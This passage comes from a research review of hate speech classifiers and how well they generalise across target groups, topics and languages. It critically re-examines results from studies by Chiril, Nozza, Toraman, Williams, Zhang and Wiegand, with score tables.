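The CNN had partial success with misogyny, catching roughly three quarters of the misogynous tweets but also flagging nearly half of the harmless ones. Most of this success came from Waseem's sexist tweets, which were still in the training data and also attack women. When the training data covered only racism and xenophobia, averaged recall fell from 0.652 to 0.532. Training on generic data did about as well as training that included the sexist tweets (0.658), which fits Bourgeade and colleagues' finding that Waseem's sexist tweets are barely better than a generic dataset for recognising the misogyny in the AMI datasets.

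Chiril and colleagues do notice that the target matters. They report that their best models lose between 1% and 12% when the training data contain nothing about it. Measured in their F1, though, the loss looks much milder than it is. On sexism the CNN falls only from 0.674 to 0.631, and 0.631 is the highest F1 for any topic in the unseen-target test. Yet by the same arithmetic as before, it caught fewer than 30 of the 3,216 sexist tweets. (The published table labels both halves of this test as training on "ethnicity", but the half that tests on racism and xenophobia must have trained on women.)

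They also present xenophobia as a small gain, because the CNN trained without the topic scored 0.595 and BERT trained with it scored 0.578. But 0.578 is easy to beat on HatEval's immigrant data, where models do badly even after training on the dataset's own tweets. The CNN did learn something, since it flagged a little under half of the hateful tweets but only about 28% of the harmless ones.

The racism result is odd, because BERT reached an averaged recall of 0.742 on these same tweets after training on the Founta dataset. Chiril and colleagues suggest that the result comes from how Waseem and Hovy sampled their tweets, since datasets built from search terms tend to contain a lot of implicit hate, which gives a model few words that signal hate to learn from.

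Overlap between the training and test data may be a second reason. Waseem's two halves share one normal class, and Chiril and colleagues list the same number of normal training tweets, 7,943, for both. They don't mention removing the shared tweets when they trained on one half and tested on the other. If they left them in, the model had already trained on about 70% of the normal tweets in the racism test. Some of those tweets argue about Islam, so the model may have learned to treat tweets on this subject as harmless before it was tested on the racist ones. The published results can't separate these two explanations.

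The unseen-target test does show that hatred of women and hatred of ethnic or religious groups are poor substitutes for each other as training data. RoBERTa, a stronger model, behaved the same way in Bourgeade and colleagues' study, where training on the gender mixture was close to useless for the race tests, and vice versa.

### Ten groups from the same four datasets

In nearly all of these tests, the new topic also comes from a new dataset. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem by extracting group-specific collections from topic-generic datasets. The annotators of some generic datasets recorded whom each post attacks, so a researcher can take hate speech against Jews and hate speech against women from the same source.

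The team used four such datasets, all in English. Civil Comments has comments from news sites. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. HateXplain has posts from Twitter and Gab, and a dataset by Kennedy and colleagues has comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For each target group, the team took equal numbers of hateful posts from each dataset, repeating some posts where a dataset had too few. They kept every group with at least 900 hateful posts, which left ten: women, Black people, Muslims and Arabs (combined because the posts often treat them as one group), LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, white people, men and Christians.

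They also took the harmless posts evenly from the four datasets and fixed the share of hateful posts at 30% in every collection. If HateXplain's annotators were unusually strict, for example, that would affect all ten collections alike. The collections differ mainly in whom their hateful posts attack.

The team then trained DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on 60% of each collection and tested it on the remaining 40% of all ten collections. They did this five times and averaged the results. They report F1 on the hateful class alone, so their scores aren't comparable with the other studies' macro-F1 scores.

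F1 was often over 70 when the training and test groups matched, but often fell below 40 when they didn't. Flagging every post would score 46 on a test set with 30% hateful posts. A model that scores under 40 may still have learned something, because it could be flagging few posts and getting most of them right, but such a model would be of little use to a moderator.

These results are better evidence that the target itself matters than the comparisons of generic and specific datasets, because both sides of the comparison here use the same sources. They also show that many datasets called "generic" are less general than the name implies. The results suggest that a model trained on a dataset that accepts any kind of hate, but consists mostly of racism against Black people, will do poorly on antisemitism.

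### Which differences between groups matter

Some pairs of groups were much closer than others. The team reduced the transfer scores to two numbers per group and plotted them, so that groups whose classifiers behaved alike appeared close together. The groups formed three clusters: religion, race and ethnicity, and gender and sexuality.

They then tested this by pooling the posts into one collection per category and repeating the experiment. F1 sometimes fell by almost half when a model trained on one category was tested on another. It fell most when a model trained on race or religion was tested on gender and sexuality, and less between race and religion. The team attributes the smaller drop to the way people who post hate blur the line between race and religion, by treating Muslims and Arabs as the same people or by attacking Jews both as a religion and as a race.

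The same study tested whether the social power of the target group affects generalisation. Some theorists, including Judith Butler and Robin Lakoff, argue that hate speech against a dominant group differs from hate speech against a marginalised one because it doesn't recall a history of violence and oppression. If this difference shows in the language, a classifier trained on one kind should generalise poorly to the other. The team labelled groups as dominant (such as white people, men and Christians) or marginalised, based on their position in North American and European societies. Models lost less performance when moving between dominant and marginalised groups than when moving between demographic categories, especially if they had been trained on hate speech against marginalised groups.

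However, the collections differ greatly in size, with 168,904 training posts in the marginalised one and 7,952 in the dominant one. Both also cover gender, race and religion, so training on hatred of women, Black people and Muslims exposes a model to all three categories before it is tested on hatred of men, white people and Christians. The result is consistent with the idea that the category matters most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of power.

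In a second, more careful test of power, the team removed hatred of dominant groups from seven datasets and replaced it with other posts, keeping each dataset's size and share of hateful posts the same. If hatred of dominant groups differs enough from other hatred to confuse a classifier, performance should improve without it.

But removing any group makes the remaining hate more uniform, and so easier to learn. The team therefore ran a control in which they removed non-dominant groups instead, choosing for each dominant group the one closest to it in frequency across the datasets. Removing the dominant groups improved performance significantly on two of the seven datasets, HateXplain and a dataset by ElSherief and colleagues. Removing the control groups also improved it on two, HateXplain and Civil Comments, and worsened it on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The team concludes that there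 is no convincing evidence that hatred of dominant groups acts as noise.

One weakness of the study is that its collections differ greatly in size, from 1,816 training posts about Christians to 27,960 about women. The team doubts that this explains much of the results, because classifiers with little training data still did well on groups in the same category, but didn't rerun the experiment with collections of equal size.

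Two details of the sampling could also bias the measured fall in scores, in opposite directions. Posts that attack, for example, Chinese women went into both the Asian collection and the women's collection, which would make transfer between those two look better than it is. The team also describes repeating posts before it describes splitting the data. If they worked in that order, some posts are in both the training and test data, and the scores for matching groups are too high. Neither effect is likely to account for a fall of 30 points or more, since the team never repeated a dataset's posts more than twice.

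### The same topic in another language

These experiments change the topic or target and try to keep everything else the same. Experiments can also keep the topic and change the language, and with it the way people express the topic. Nozza (2021) did this in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* for hatred of immigrants and hatred of women in English, Spanish and Italian. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no training examples in the test language.

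She used multilingual BERT, which Google pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, so the model can process all three languages to some degree before it is trained on any hate speech. The English and Spanish data come from HatEval, and the Italian data come from two competitions in 2018, one on misogyny and one on hatred of immigrants. All these datasets use the same definitions and were built in much the same way, so the comparison is cleaner than most.

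Her datasets still differed in size and kept the official split between training and test tweets, which causes so much trouble in HatEval's English data. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, therefore repeated the experiment. They pooled each dataset's training and test tweets, split them again at random, and cut every dataset to 2,591 tweets, 1,618 of them for training. They averaged the results of five runs. The table shows macro-F1 for multilingual BERT in both studies, with the range over the two other training languages.

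| Test data | Nozza, same language | Nozza, other languages | Montariol and colleagues, same language | Montariol and colleagues, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, English | 36.8 | 59.6 to 63.5 | 72.5 | 59.4 to 62.8 |
| Immigrants, Spanish | 63.0 | 63.3 to 66.6 | 80.9 | 48.5 to 54.8 |
| Immigrants, Italian | 77.7 | 59.0 to 68.3 | 76.3 | 58.5 to 63.8 |
| Women, English | 55.9 | 54.5 to 55.8 | 75.2 | 46.3 to 54.5 |
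| Women, Spanish | 83.9 | 46.3 to 54.6 | 76.9 | 41.7 to 53.6 |
| Women, Italian | 80.8 | 33.7 to 44.9 | 88.3 | 40.5 to 43.4 |

The first row bears on the HatEval reversal, in which models trained on other data beat models trained on HatEval's own tweets about immigrants. Nozza found a similar reversal, with Italian and Spanish training data beating English on the English test by more than 20 points. She traced part of the problem to hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the organisers had used to find tweets and her model learned to treat as proof of hate. Removing them raised the score from 36.8 to 43.8. With the random split, the score was 72.5 despite using barely a third of the training data, and English training was again the best choice. The topic was the same in both studies, so the reversal came from the mismatch between HatEval's official training and test tweets.

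Nozza concluded that detection of hatred of immigrants transfers well between languages and detection of hatred of women doesn't. The rerun supports only the claim about women. Montariol and colleagues count a transfer as failed when it loses more than 25% of the same-language score. By that measure, none of Nozza's six transfers failed for immigrants, and four of six failed for women. In the rerun, two of six failed for immigrants and all six failed for women. On average, changing the language lowered the score by about 19 points for hatred of immigrants and 33 for hatred of women. Training and testing on a random split of one collection inflates the same-language scores, so the true losses are probably somewhat smaller, but transfer is still clearly worse for hatred of women.

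The reason seems to be swearing. Italian and Spanish have common exclamations built from insults to women, which people use when they are annoyed or surprised and no woman is involved. One Italian tweet uses such an exclamation in asking how anyone can break a washing machine. English has no close equivalent, so a model that hasn't been trained on Italian treats the words as literal insults and flags the tweet as misogyny.

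Nozza found that 294 of the 1,000 tweets in the Italian test set on hate speech against women contain one of these exclamations. The model trained on Italian labelled 291 of them correctly, and the model trained on other languages only 9. In Spanish, such words appear in 627 of 799 test tweets, of which the model trained on Spanish labelled 514 correctly and the model trained on other languages 365. These shares are so high partly because the organisers used such words to search for tweets. Part of the apparent failure between languages is therefore another side effect of keyword search, and the drop in performance would presumably be smaller on ordinary Italian posts.

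She then trained models on data without the exclamations. The score rose from 33.7 to 62.7 for Spanish to Italian and from 44.9 to 66.2 for English to Italian, both still well below the 80.8 from training on Italian. The score for Italian to Spanish hardly changed, from 46.3 to 47.9, so the exclamations explain a large part of the loss only in some directions.

Adding a few training examples in the test language helped a lot. When Nozza mixed 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, into the English and Spanish data, the score on Italian rose from 44.0 to 66.0. Adding about 29 Spanish tweets raised the score on Spanish from 60.3 to 70.2. These scores are averages over ten random draws of tweets.

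Pretraining on informal language also helps. Montariol and colleagues repeated their tests with XLM-T, a multilingual model further trained on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. Its average loss on hatred of women was about 22 points instead of 33. XLM-T's training data included millions of Italian tweets, where these exclamations also appear in harmless use, but some of the gain may come from XLM-T being a larger model than multilingual BERT.

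Nozza also warns against merging the topics. When she pooled hate speech against immigrants and women, transfer scores ranged from 51 to 63, which looks tolerable but masks the failure on women. Earlier researchers had tested the two topics together and concluded that transfer between languages was effective.

### Fourteen languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) ran a much larger test of transfer between languages. They trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on hate speech data in one language at a time and tested it on all 14 languages, including Turkish, Urdu, Korean and Chinese. Where a dataset was large enough, they sampled about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 harmless training posts, so that English wouldn't do best simply because it had more data. Five datasets were too small for this, and the Persian one has only about 1,000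 hateful training posts.

Models did well when tested on the language they were trained on, with macro-F1 between 75 and 96. Scores on other languages varied widely. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, and one trained on English scored 78 on French. But a model trained on Bengali scored 42 on German, and one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic, both below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing.

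Languages transferred well to one another within five clusters: Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and English, French, Spanish and German. The same clusters appeared in a repeat of the experiment with two smaller Google models, Gemma-3 and Gemma-4.

To explain the pattern, Bokaei and colleagues compared the 182 pairs of different languages on three measures. Transfer correlated most strongly with similarity in grammar and ancestry (rank correlation 0.46), followed by overlap in the years of collection (0.35), which they could calculate only for pairs with known dates. Difference in dataset size had a weak negative correlation (−0.19). Even similarity in grammar and ancestry accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Arabic transfers to Persian with a score of 80, for example, although the languages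 belong to different families and the two datasets don't overlap in time.

Some of their claims are stronger than their figures. They write that models trained on Arabic or Indonesian outperform a Persian model on Persian, but the scores are 80 and 79 against 80. They say much the same of Urdu on Hindi and Bengali, where LLaMA's scores are level. (With Gemma-3, Urdu training does beat Hindi training on Hindi, by 82 to 75.)

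Training one model on all the languages of a cluster improved on single-language training. The paper reports an average gain of 5.62 points, but the gains it lists for individual languages average about 3. These gains are still more consistent than the results of pooling all 14 languages, which raised Spanish by 5 points but lowered Persian and Malay by 16 each.

They also removed one language at a time from a cluster's training data and tested the model on that language. A model trained on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian scored 83 on Persian, 3 points above the Persian model. This is the study's closest result to a successful test on an unseen group. The test isn't fully independent, since the team chose the clusters using the same scores, and the Persian model is easy to beat because Persian has so little training data.

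Bokaei and colleagues read through examples and found that models can recognise open, extreme hate in almost any other language, however distant. A model trained on Persian correctly flagged a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. But hate expressed through allusion transfers poorly. A model trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that belittled women by recalling how a Tang emperor lost his reputation through the Yang family, while one trained on Korean did much better on posts of this sort. Bokaei and colleagues suggest shared culture as a possible reason but say they haven't measured it.

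They also could not fully control for topic. Their datasets contain different mixtures of religious, political and other hate, so the good transfer from Arabic to Persian may partly reflect shared topics. They doubt that shared topics fully explain it, because the English and French datasets also contain religious and political hate but help much less with Persian. Of the language studies covered here, only Nozza's and its rerun hold the topic fixed, and they cover two topics in three European languages.

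## Experiments on datasets built to compare topics

Most of the datasets compared so far came from different teams. The effect of a new topic on performance is easier to isolate with a single dataset that covers several topics, using the same platform and guidelines throughout. Two teams have built such datasets from tweets, and a third had language models write the posts. On the tweet datasets, performance drops much less on new topics than in most of the comparisons above, partly for reasons that have little to do with topic.

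### Five topics in English and Turkish

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish from 2020 and early 2021, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They found the tweets with lists of mostly neutral keywords, such as "church" and "Muslim" for religion, "female" and "gay" for gender, and "referee" and "Barcelona" for sports. Five students from a pool of 20 labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal, using the same guidelines for every topic. Their agreement was modest, at about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

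A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked or threatened people because of some identifying trait, and as offensive if it only insulted or humiliated them. Under these definitions, 7% of the English tweets and 28% of the Turkish tweets are hateful. Politics and sports are subjects of conversation rather than kinds of hate, and some tweets labelled hateful in these topics are not hate speech in the usual sense. One example is an athlete's boast that he would kill anyone he ran into at full speed.

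The team trained BERT on 18,000 tweets about one topic and tested it on 2,000 tweets about each topic, repeating this ten times with different splits. For Turkish they used a BERT pretrained on Turkish text. They then calculated what they call the recovery ratio:

recovery = (score on topic B after training on topic A) / (score on topic B after training on topic B)

A model trained on gender scores 0.799 on gender, while one trained on religion scores about 0.735 on gender, or 92% as much. Averaged over all pairs of topics, this ratio is 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. An English model therefore loses about 3 points out of 100 on average when it is trained on a different topic from the one it is tested on. The ratio compares the two models' scores and is not the share of hateful tweets a model finds.

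The underlying score is weighted F1, the mean of the three classes' F1 scores weighted by number of tweets. In the English data the normal class gets 66% of the weight and the hateful class 7%, so a model can score well without finding any hate. The table gives each topic's average recovery as a test topic and as a training topic. The "all normal" columns, calculated from the class counts, give the recovery of a model that labels every tweet normal.

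| Topic | English, tested on it | English, trained on it | English, all normal | Turkish, tested on it | Turkish, trained on it | Turkish, all normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 98% | 96% | 66% | 93% | 94% | 23% |
| Gender | 91% | 99% | 58% | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Race | 96% | 96% | 75% | 94% | 95% | 43% |
| Politics | 98% | 95% | 59% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Sports | 97% | 94% | 60% | 94% | 88% | 17% |

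A model that had learned nothing would recover 64% on average in English and 32% in Turkish. After subtracting this baseline from each score, models trained on another topic keep about 89% of their advantage in English and 88% in Turkish, so the two languages are closer than the published averages suggest.

The Turkish result is better evidence about hate. In the English gender test, hateful tweets account for 6.6% of the weight in the score. A model that missed all of them would lose at most 0.066 from that class, or 8% of its score, plus a little from the other classes. The average loss on gender is about that size, so the English figures can't rule out that models fail on hateful tweets. In Turkish, hateful tweets make up between 14% and 38% of each topic, so such a failure would be hard to miss in the scores.

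In English, gender is the hardest topic to cover with training data from other topics, but it is also the best topic to train on. In Turkish, politics is slightly harder to cover than gender. Toraman and colleagues suggest that topics share vocabulary, for example in tweets about women's sports or women in politics, and that Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, may behave differently. They did not test either idea.

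They name sports as the worst topic to train on because a sports model's score falls by 11% in English and 15% in Turkish when it is tested on other topics. But these drops are measured from the model's score on sports itself, which is the highest same-topic score of the five topics. Measured by recovery, sports is about level with politics in English and clearly last only in Turkish.

The same study also tested a BERT model already trained on HateXplain, a dataset with different annotators and guidelines, on its English tweets without further training. The model's weighted F1 was 0.769, against 0.816 for a BERT trained on the study's own tweets. The team describes this as limited generalisation, yet it is 94% of the score of the model trained on their tweets, barely below the 96% recovered when the topic changed. Removing four fifths of the training tweets lowered the score by only 2%. Either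 these changes matter little or weighted F1 is too coarse to show their effect.

### Footballers and politicians

Selecting tweets by keyword shows what they mention, but not necessarily whom they attack. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore started from the targets. They listed the Twitter accounts of 590 British members of parliament (MPs) and 1,024 players in England's top men's and women's football leagues, and collected tweets that mentioned or replied to them. They kept 7,000 tweets for each of four groups: male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs. They split each group's tweets into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 3,000 for testing.

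The test tweets are a random sample, so abuse is as rare in them as on Twitter. Abuse makes up 13% of the test tweets to male MPs and 1% of those to female footballers. Half of the training tweets contain a word from a list of profanities and identity terms, which gives the models more abuse to learn from.

The study measures abuse in general, not only hate speech. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive, and "abusive" covers any insult, threat or mockery, whether or not it concerns a group characteristic. A preliminary keyword analysis suggested that attacks on identity are a small part of the abuse. The scores are macro-F1 over all four labels, so performance on positive tweets counts as much as performance on abusive ones. Privacy rules prevent the team from releasing the tweets, so other researchers can't rescore the models on hate speech alone.

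The table shows the results for DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, trained on two groups at a time (6,000 tweets). The last column gives the score of a model trained on the same kind of target as the one used for testing in the third column.

| Trained on tweets to | Tested on the same kind of target | Tested on the other kind | Model trained on that other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.718 | 0.724 (women) | 0.722 |
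| Women | 0.722 | 0.690 (men) | 0.718 |
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.576 (MPs) | 0.682 |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.560 (footballers) | 0.654 |

Changing the target's gender lowered scores by 0 to 3 points, while changing the target's profession lowered them by about 10. Toraman and colleagues' recovery ratio was therefore 96% to 100% for gender and about 85% for profession.

The models trained on a single group show the same pattern in the appendix, which lists their best scores from three runs. On average, switching gender within a profession lowers the score by about 2 points, switching profession lowers it by 11, and switching both also lowers it by 11. Training on tweets to male footballers even gave a better score on female footballers (0.719) than training on tweets to female footballers (0.676). This may be because the men's training set has 867 abusive tweets and the women's has 481. The women's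 test set has only 43 abusive tweets, so its scores are also unstable.

The easy transfer between men and women is consistent with the earlier finding that models trained on other topics miss misogyny. Most insults to female MPs in this dataset probably attack them as politicians rather than as women. The study shows that the target's gender matters little when the abuse is mostly about something other than gender.

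The 10- or 11-point loss between professions is harder to interpret, because the annotators and the mix of labels changed too. Crowdworkers, more than half of them from Venezuela, labelled the football tweets. They struggled with the MP tweets, so the team switched to 23 trained annotators, most of them British. Annotator agreement was 0.50 on the football tweets and 0.67 on the MP tweets. Most tweets to footballers are positive, while about half of those to MPs are critical. The loss is therefore an upper limit on the effect of changing the subject.

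Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of the training data's variety from the effect of its size. In one set of runs, they trained every model on 3,000 tweets in total, divided equally among the groups it covered. In the other, they used 3,000 tweets per group. The table shows average scores on the combined test tweets of all four groups.

| Groups in training | 3,000 tweets in total | 3,000 tweets per group |
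|---|---|---|
| Male footballers only | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Both football groups | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| Both MP groups | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| Male footballers and male MPs | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| All four | 0.701 | 0.731 |

A model trained on 1,500 tweets to male footballers and 1,500 to male MPs beat models trained on 6,000 tweets to a single profession. Increasing the data for all four groups from 3,000 tweets to 12,000 added only 3 points. But the combined test includes both professions, so much of the mixed model's advantage comes from training on both, and it isn't evidence of transfer to a profession missing from the training data.

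Small amounts of new data also helped, as in Nozza's experiments on other languages. The team took models trained on tweets about one group and trained them further on a few tweets about another. In almost every case, 125 new tweets clearly improved performance on the new group, and going beyond 500 added little, except when adapting models from male footballers to male MPs. The models mostly kept their performance on the original group.

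### One target group or thirty-four

Language models can write any number of posts about any group, so researchers can treat every group identically. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write descriptions of imaginary speakers based on hateful 4chan posts, and added other descriptions from a general collection. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each speaker gave positive or negative views of each of 34 groups. Six automatic judges voted on each text, and four votes were enough to label it hateful. From 791,283 texts, the team selected up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless ones per group, 67,452 in all. Human annotators agreed with the judges on 87% of a sample of 400.

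The team then picked 12 groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, did badly without further training. For each group, they trained a copy of the model on about 2,000 texts about that group alone. They trained one more copy on all 67,000 texts. They tested all the copies on HateBenchSet, a benchmark of 7,838 texts that covers the same 34 groups and was also written by language models. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

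| Target group | No training | About 2,000 texts on this group | About 67,000 texts on all 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Migrant workers | 33.2 | 69.2 | 84.3 |
| Black people | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
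| White people | 30.4 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
| People with cognitive disabilities | 17.6 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Average | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Models trained on the broad set did better for all 12 groups, by between 5 points (Asian people) and 49 points (Christians). Zhang and colleagues conclude that patterns learned from hatred of other groups help a model recognise hatred of the groups with the weakest results. The comparison can't show this, because the broad set is larger as well as broader. It has about 34 times as many texts, including the 2,000 about the group being tested.

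The narrow models were also surprisingly weak. A model trained on 2,000 texts about Christians scored only 4 points more on hatred of Christians than a model with no training, whereas in most of the experiments above, models did well when tested on the group they were trained on. The half-billion-parameter Qwen may need more than 2,000 examples to learn the task, whatever they are about. Each group also has only about 230 test texts on average, so individual rows could shift by several points in another run.

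A fairer test in the same paper holds the number of training texts fixed. It uses DeBERTa-v3 and averages F1 over four benchmarks, three of them written by people. With 2,000 texts from all eight generators, increasing the number of groups from one to 34 raised the score from 70.8 to 72.6. With 10,000 texts from a single generator, increasing it from five to 34 raised the score from 72.4 to 74.7. Both gains are about 2 points, compared with an average of 24 in the Qwen experiment.

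Even these figures are uncertain, because the paper's prose gives different ones for the same runs (68.9 to 69.3 in one case and 69.1 to 75.8 in the other). The significance tests match the table. One of those tests attributes 10.2 points to group coverage, but this is exactly the difference between training on 2,000 texts about one group and on 10,000 texts about 34, so dataset size varies too. A model trained on 10,000 texts about five groups (76.4) also beat models trained on 20,000 texts about ten groups (74.3) and 34,000 about seventeen (75.6). If breadth were the main cause of the improvement, scores should have risen with the number of groups.

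Zhang and colleagues also ran existing detectors on a benchmark of six recent subjects, among them hatred of Asian people, ageism, masks and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate speech datasets, scored 77 on anti-Asian hate but only 41 to 43 on ageism, masks and the Capitol. Hostility over masks doesn't attack a group defined by race or religion, so training on hate speech probably helped less with that subject. After further training on 540 synthetic texts about the six subjects, the detector's overall score rose from 61.1 to 72.7, with the smallest gain on anti-Asian hate.

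### Why the losses look smaller

Toraman and colleagues' models lost about 3 points of weighted F1 in English and 6 in Turkish when the topic changed. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts the usual loss between whole datasets at 20 to 40 points of macro-F1. The gap between these figures can't simply be attributed to other differences between datasets, because *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, which re-cut existing datasets by target group and also kept the sources equal, found that F1 fell from over 70 to under 40. This large loss and Toraman and colleagues' small one both come from controlled comparisons, so something else must explain the difference.

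The clearest difference between the studies is how they scored the models. The re-cut study used F1 on the hateful class alone, whereas the hateful class made up 7% of Toraman and colleagues' English score. This can explain much of the gap in English. It can explain less in Turkish, where the hateful class is four times as large and the models still kept 88% of their advantage over a model that flags nothing. Toraman and colleagues report no transfer scores for hateful tweets alone, so the size of the effect can only be estimated.

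Swearing may also help explain why models transfer between topics. Offensive tweets make up 27% of the English data, and people use much the same swear words whatever the topic. A simple classifier that only weighs individual words scored 0.779 on the English tweets, against 0.816 for BERT, and Toraman and colleagues suspect that it came so close because of slurs and curses. Williams and colleagues come closer to testing this. Across their pairs of groups, the share of vocabulary that two training sets had in common correlated at 0.7 with how well models transferred. But their measure counts every word, including football terms and the names of political parties as well as insults.

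Neither team removed the profanity and measured transfer again. *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2022) studies abusive sentences that contain no abusive words, and reports that its approach generalises across identity groups and languages. Shared profanity therefore can't be the only thing that transfers, at least for a method designed for implicit abuse.

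Shared guidelines explain less of the difference than one might expect. In the re-cut study, every group's collection had the same mixture of guidelines, and the losses were still steep. Guidelines may well account for part of the 20 to 40 points lost between unrelated datasets, but the two relevant results disagree. In the football and politics study, the larger loss came where the annotators changed, though the subject changed with them. The HateXplain model, trained on data labelled under different guidelines, recovered 94% of the score on Toraman and colleagues' tweets.

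The make-up of the normal class is a stronger explanation. Toraman and colleagues collected their hateful, offensive and normal tweets with the same keywords, so a word like "Muslim" appears in all three classes and is a poor clue to the label. In the re-cut study, the harmless posts in a group's collection were annotated with either no target group or the same one as the hateful posts. If most of them concern no group, a model trained on the women's collection can learn to treat a mention of women as a sign of hate. That clue does not help it detect hatred of Jews, so it will flag little.

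Researchers haven't tested this account on the re-cut collections, but Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tested the general point directly in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. They automatically grouped the harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset into topics, inspected each topic's keywords, and found that the comments lean towards subjects specific to that platform. When they removed the platform-specific comments, models trained on the rest did better on other datasets and no worse on Wikipedia. The harmless comments in a dataset can therefore cause part of what looks like a failure to recognise new hate.

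How a team chooses its targets also matters. Toraman and colleagues' topics are broad. Their race keywords include "Syrian", "American" and "Greek", so a model trained on race sees attacks on many groups. Tweets in different topics can also attack the same group, because the team sorted them by keyword. In one hateful tweet filed under gender, the writer tells an opponent of gay marriage to die, and a tweet found with the word "president" could attack immigrants. The re-cut study grouped its data by the target that annotators had recorded, which makes its groups much more distinct.

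Broad topics alone don't remove the loss, however, since the re-cut study still found steep losses after pooling its groups into broad categories. Toraman and colleagues' mild results more likely come from overlap between their topics, which they could have measured by having annotators record whom each hateful tweet attacks.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) builds some test posts by combining unseen targets with familiar threats, comparisons and opinions, and others by combining familiar targets with unseen threats. Because only one part changes at a time, a researcher can tell whether a model failed on the group or on the wording. Neither collection of tweets allows this, since people who attack a different group also tend to use different words.

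The loss due to topic therefore depends on what counts as a topic. For broad, overlapping subjects that share a normal class, it is around a tenth of what the model had learned, judging by the Turkish tweets. For a single target group, the re-cut study suggests a loss of 30 points or more of F1 on hateful posts, though some of that may come from the study's normal class. The loss in the earlier comparison of misogyny datasets with Waseem's sexist tweets falls in between.

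## What the texts in the datasets show about the causes

Transfer scores show how much performance a model loses on a new topic, but not what it learned instead of how to recognise hate speech. To find out, several teams examined the datasets by counting words, tracing authors, sorting comments by subject and comparing the instructions given to annotators. The causes they found overlap, and most datasets have more than one.

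### Search terms and prolific authors

A dataset's search terms largely decide what its hateful posts are about. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured which words go with abuse in English datasets. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares two shares:

PMI(word, abuse) = log (share of posts containing the word that are abusive / share of all posts that are abusive)

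PMI compares the share of posts containing a word that are abusive with the share of all posts in the dataset that are abusive. A word that is equally common in abusive and other posts scores 0. The overall share is the same for every word, so PMI ranks words by how reliably they indicate abuse in that dataset, regardless of their meaning.

In Founta, which is close to a random sample of Twitter, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem, the list starts with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many tweets in Waseem discuss whether women are fit to commentate on football, and these words appear almost only in the sexist tweets. Other datasets built around topics have the same problem of inoffensive words predicting abuse. In one by Warner and Hirschberg, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the best predictors, because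 of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In a Facebook dataset, common Arabic first names predict abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained FastText, a simple and fast classifier, on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 70% of the tweets, but at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 13 of every 14 flagged tweets were not. When the team deleted 25 topic words from the dataset, 0.2% of its vocabulary, the within-dataset macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The full effect of topic words is probably larger, because the team picked the 25 from the top 100 words and left any other topic words in.

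Prolific authors cause a similar problem. One account wrote 99% of Waseem's racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by learning a few people's style and favourite subjects, which doesn't help it detect hate speech by others.

Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five to see whether how a team collects posts affects generalisation. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class, so the scores cover abuse in general, not only hate speech. The last column below shows the average of their published macro-F1 scores.

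| Training data | Collection | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | Score on itself | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | near-random | 77% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | near-random | 76% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | near-random | 65% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | by topic | 51% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | by topic | 44% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
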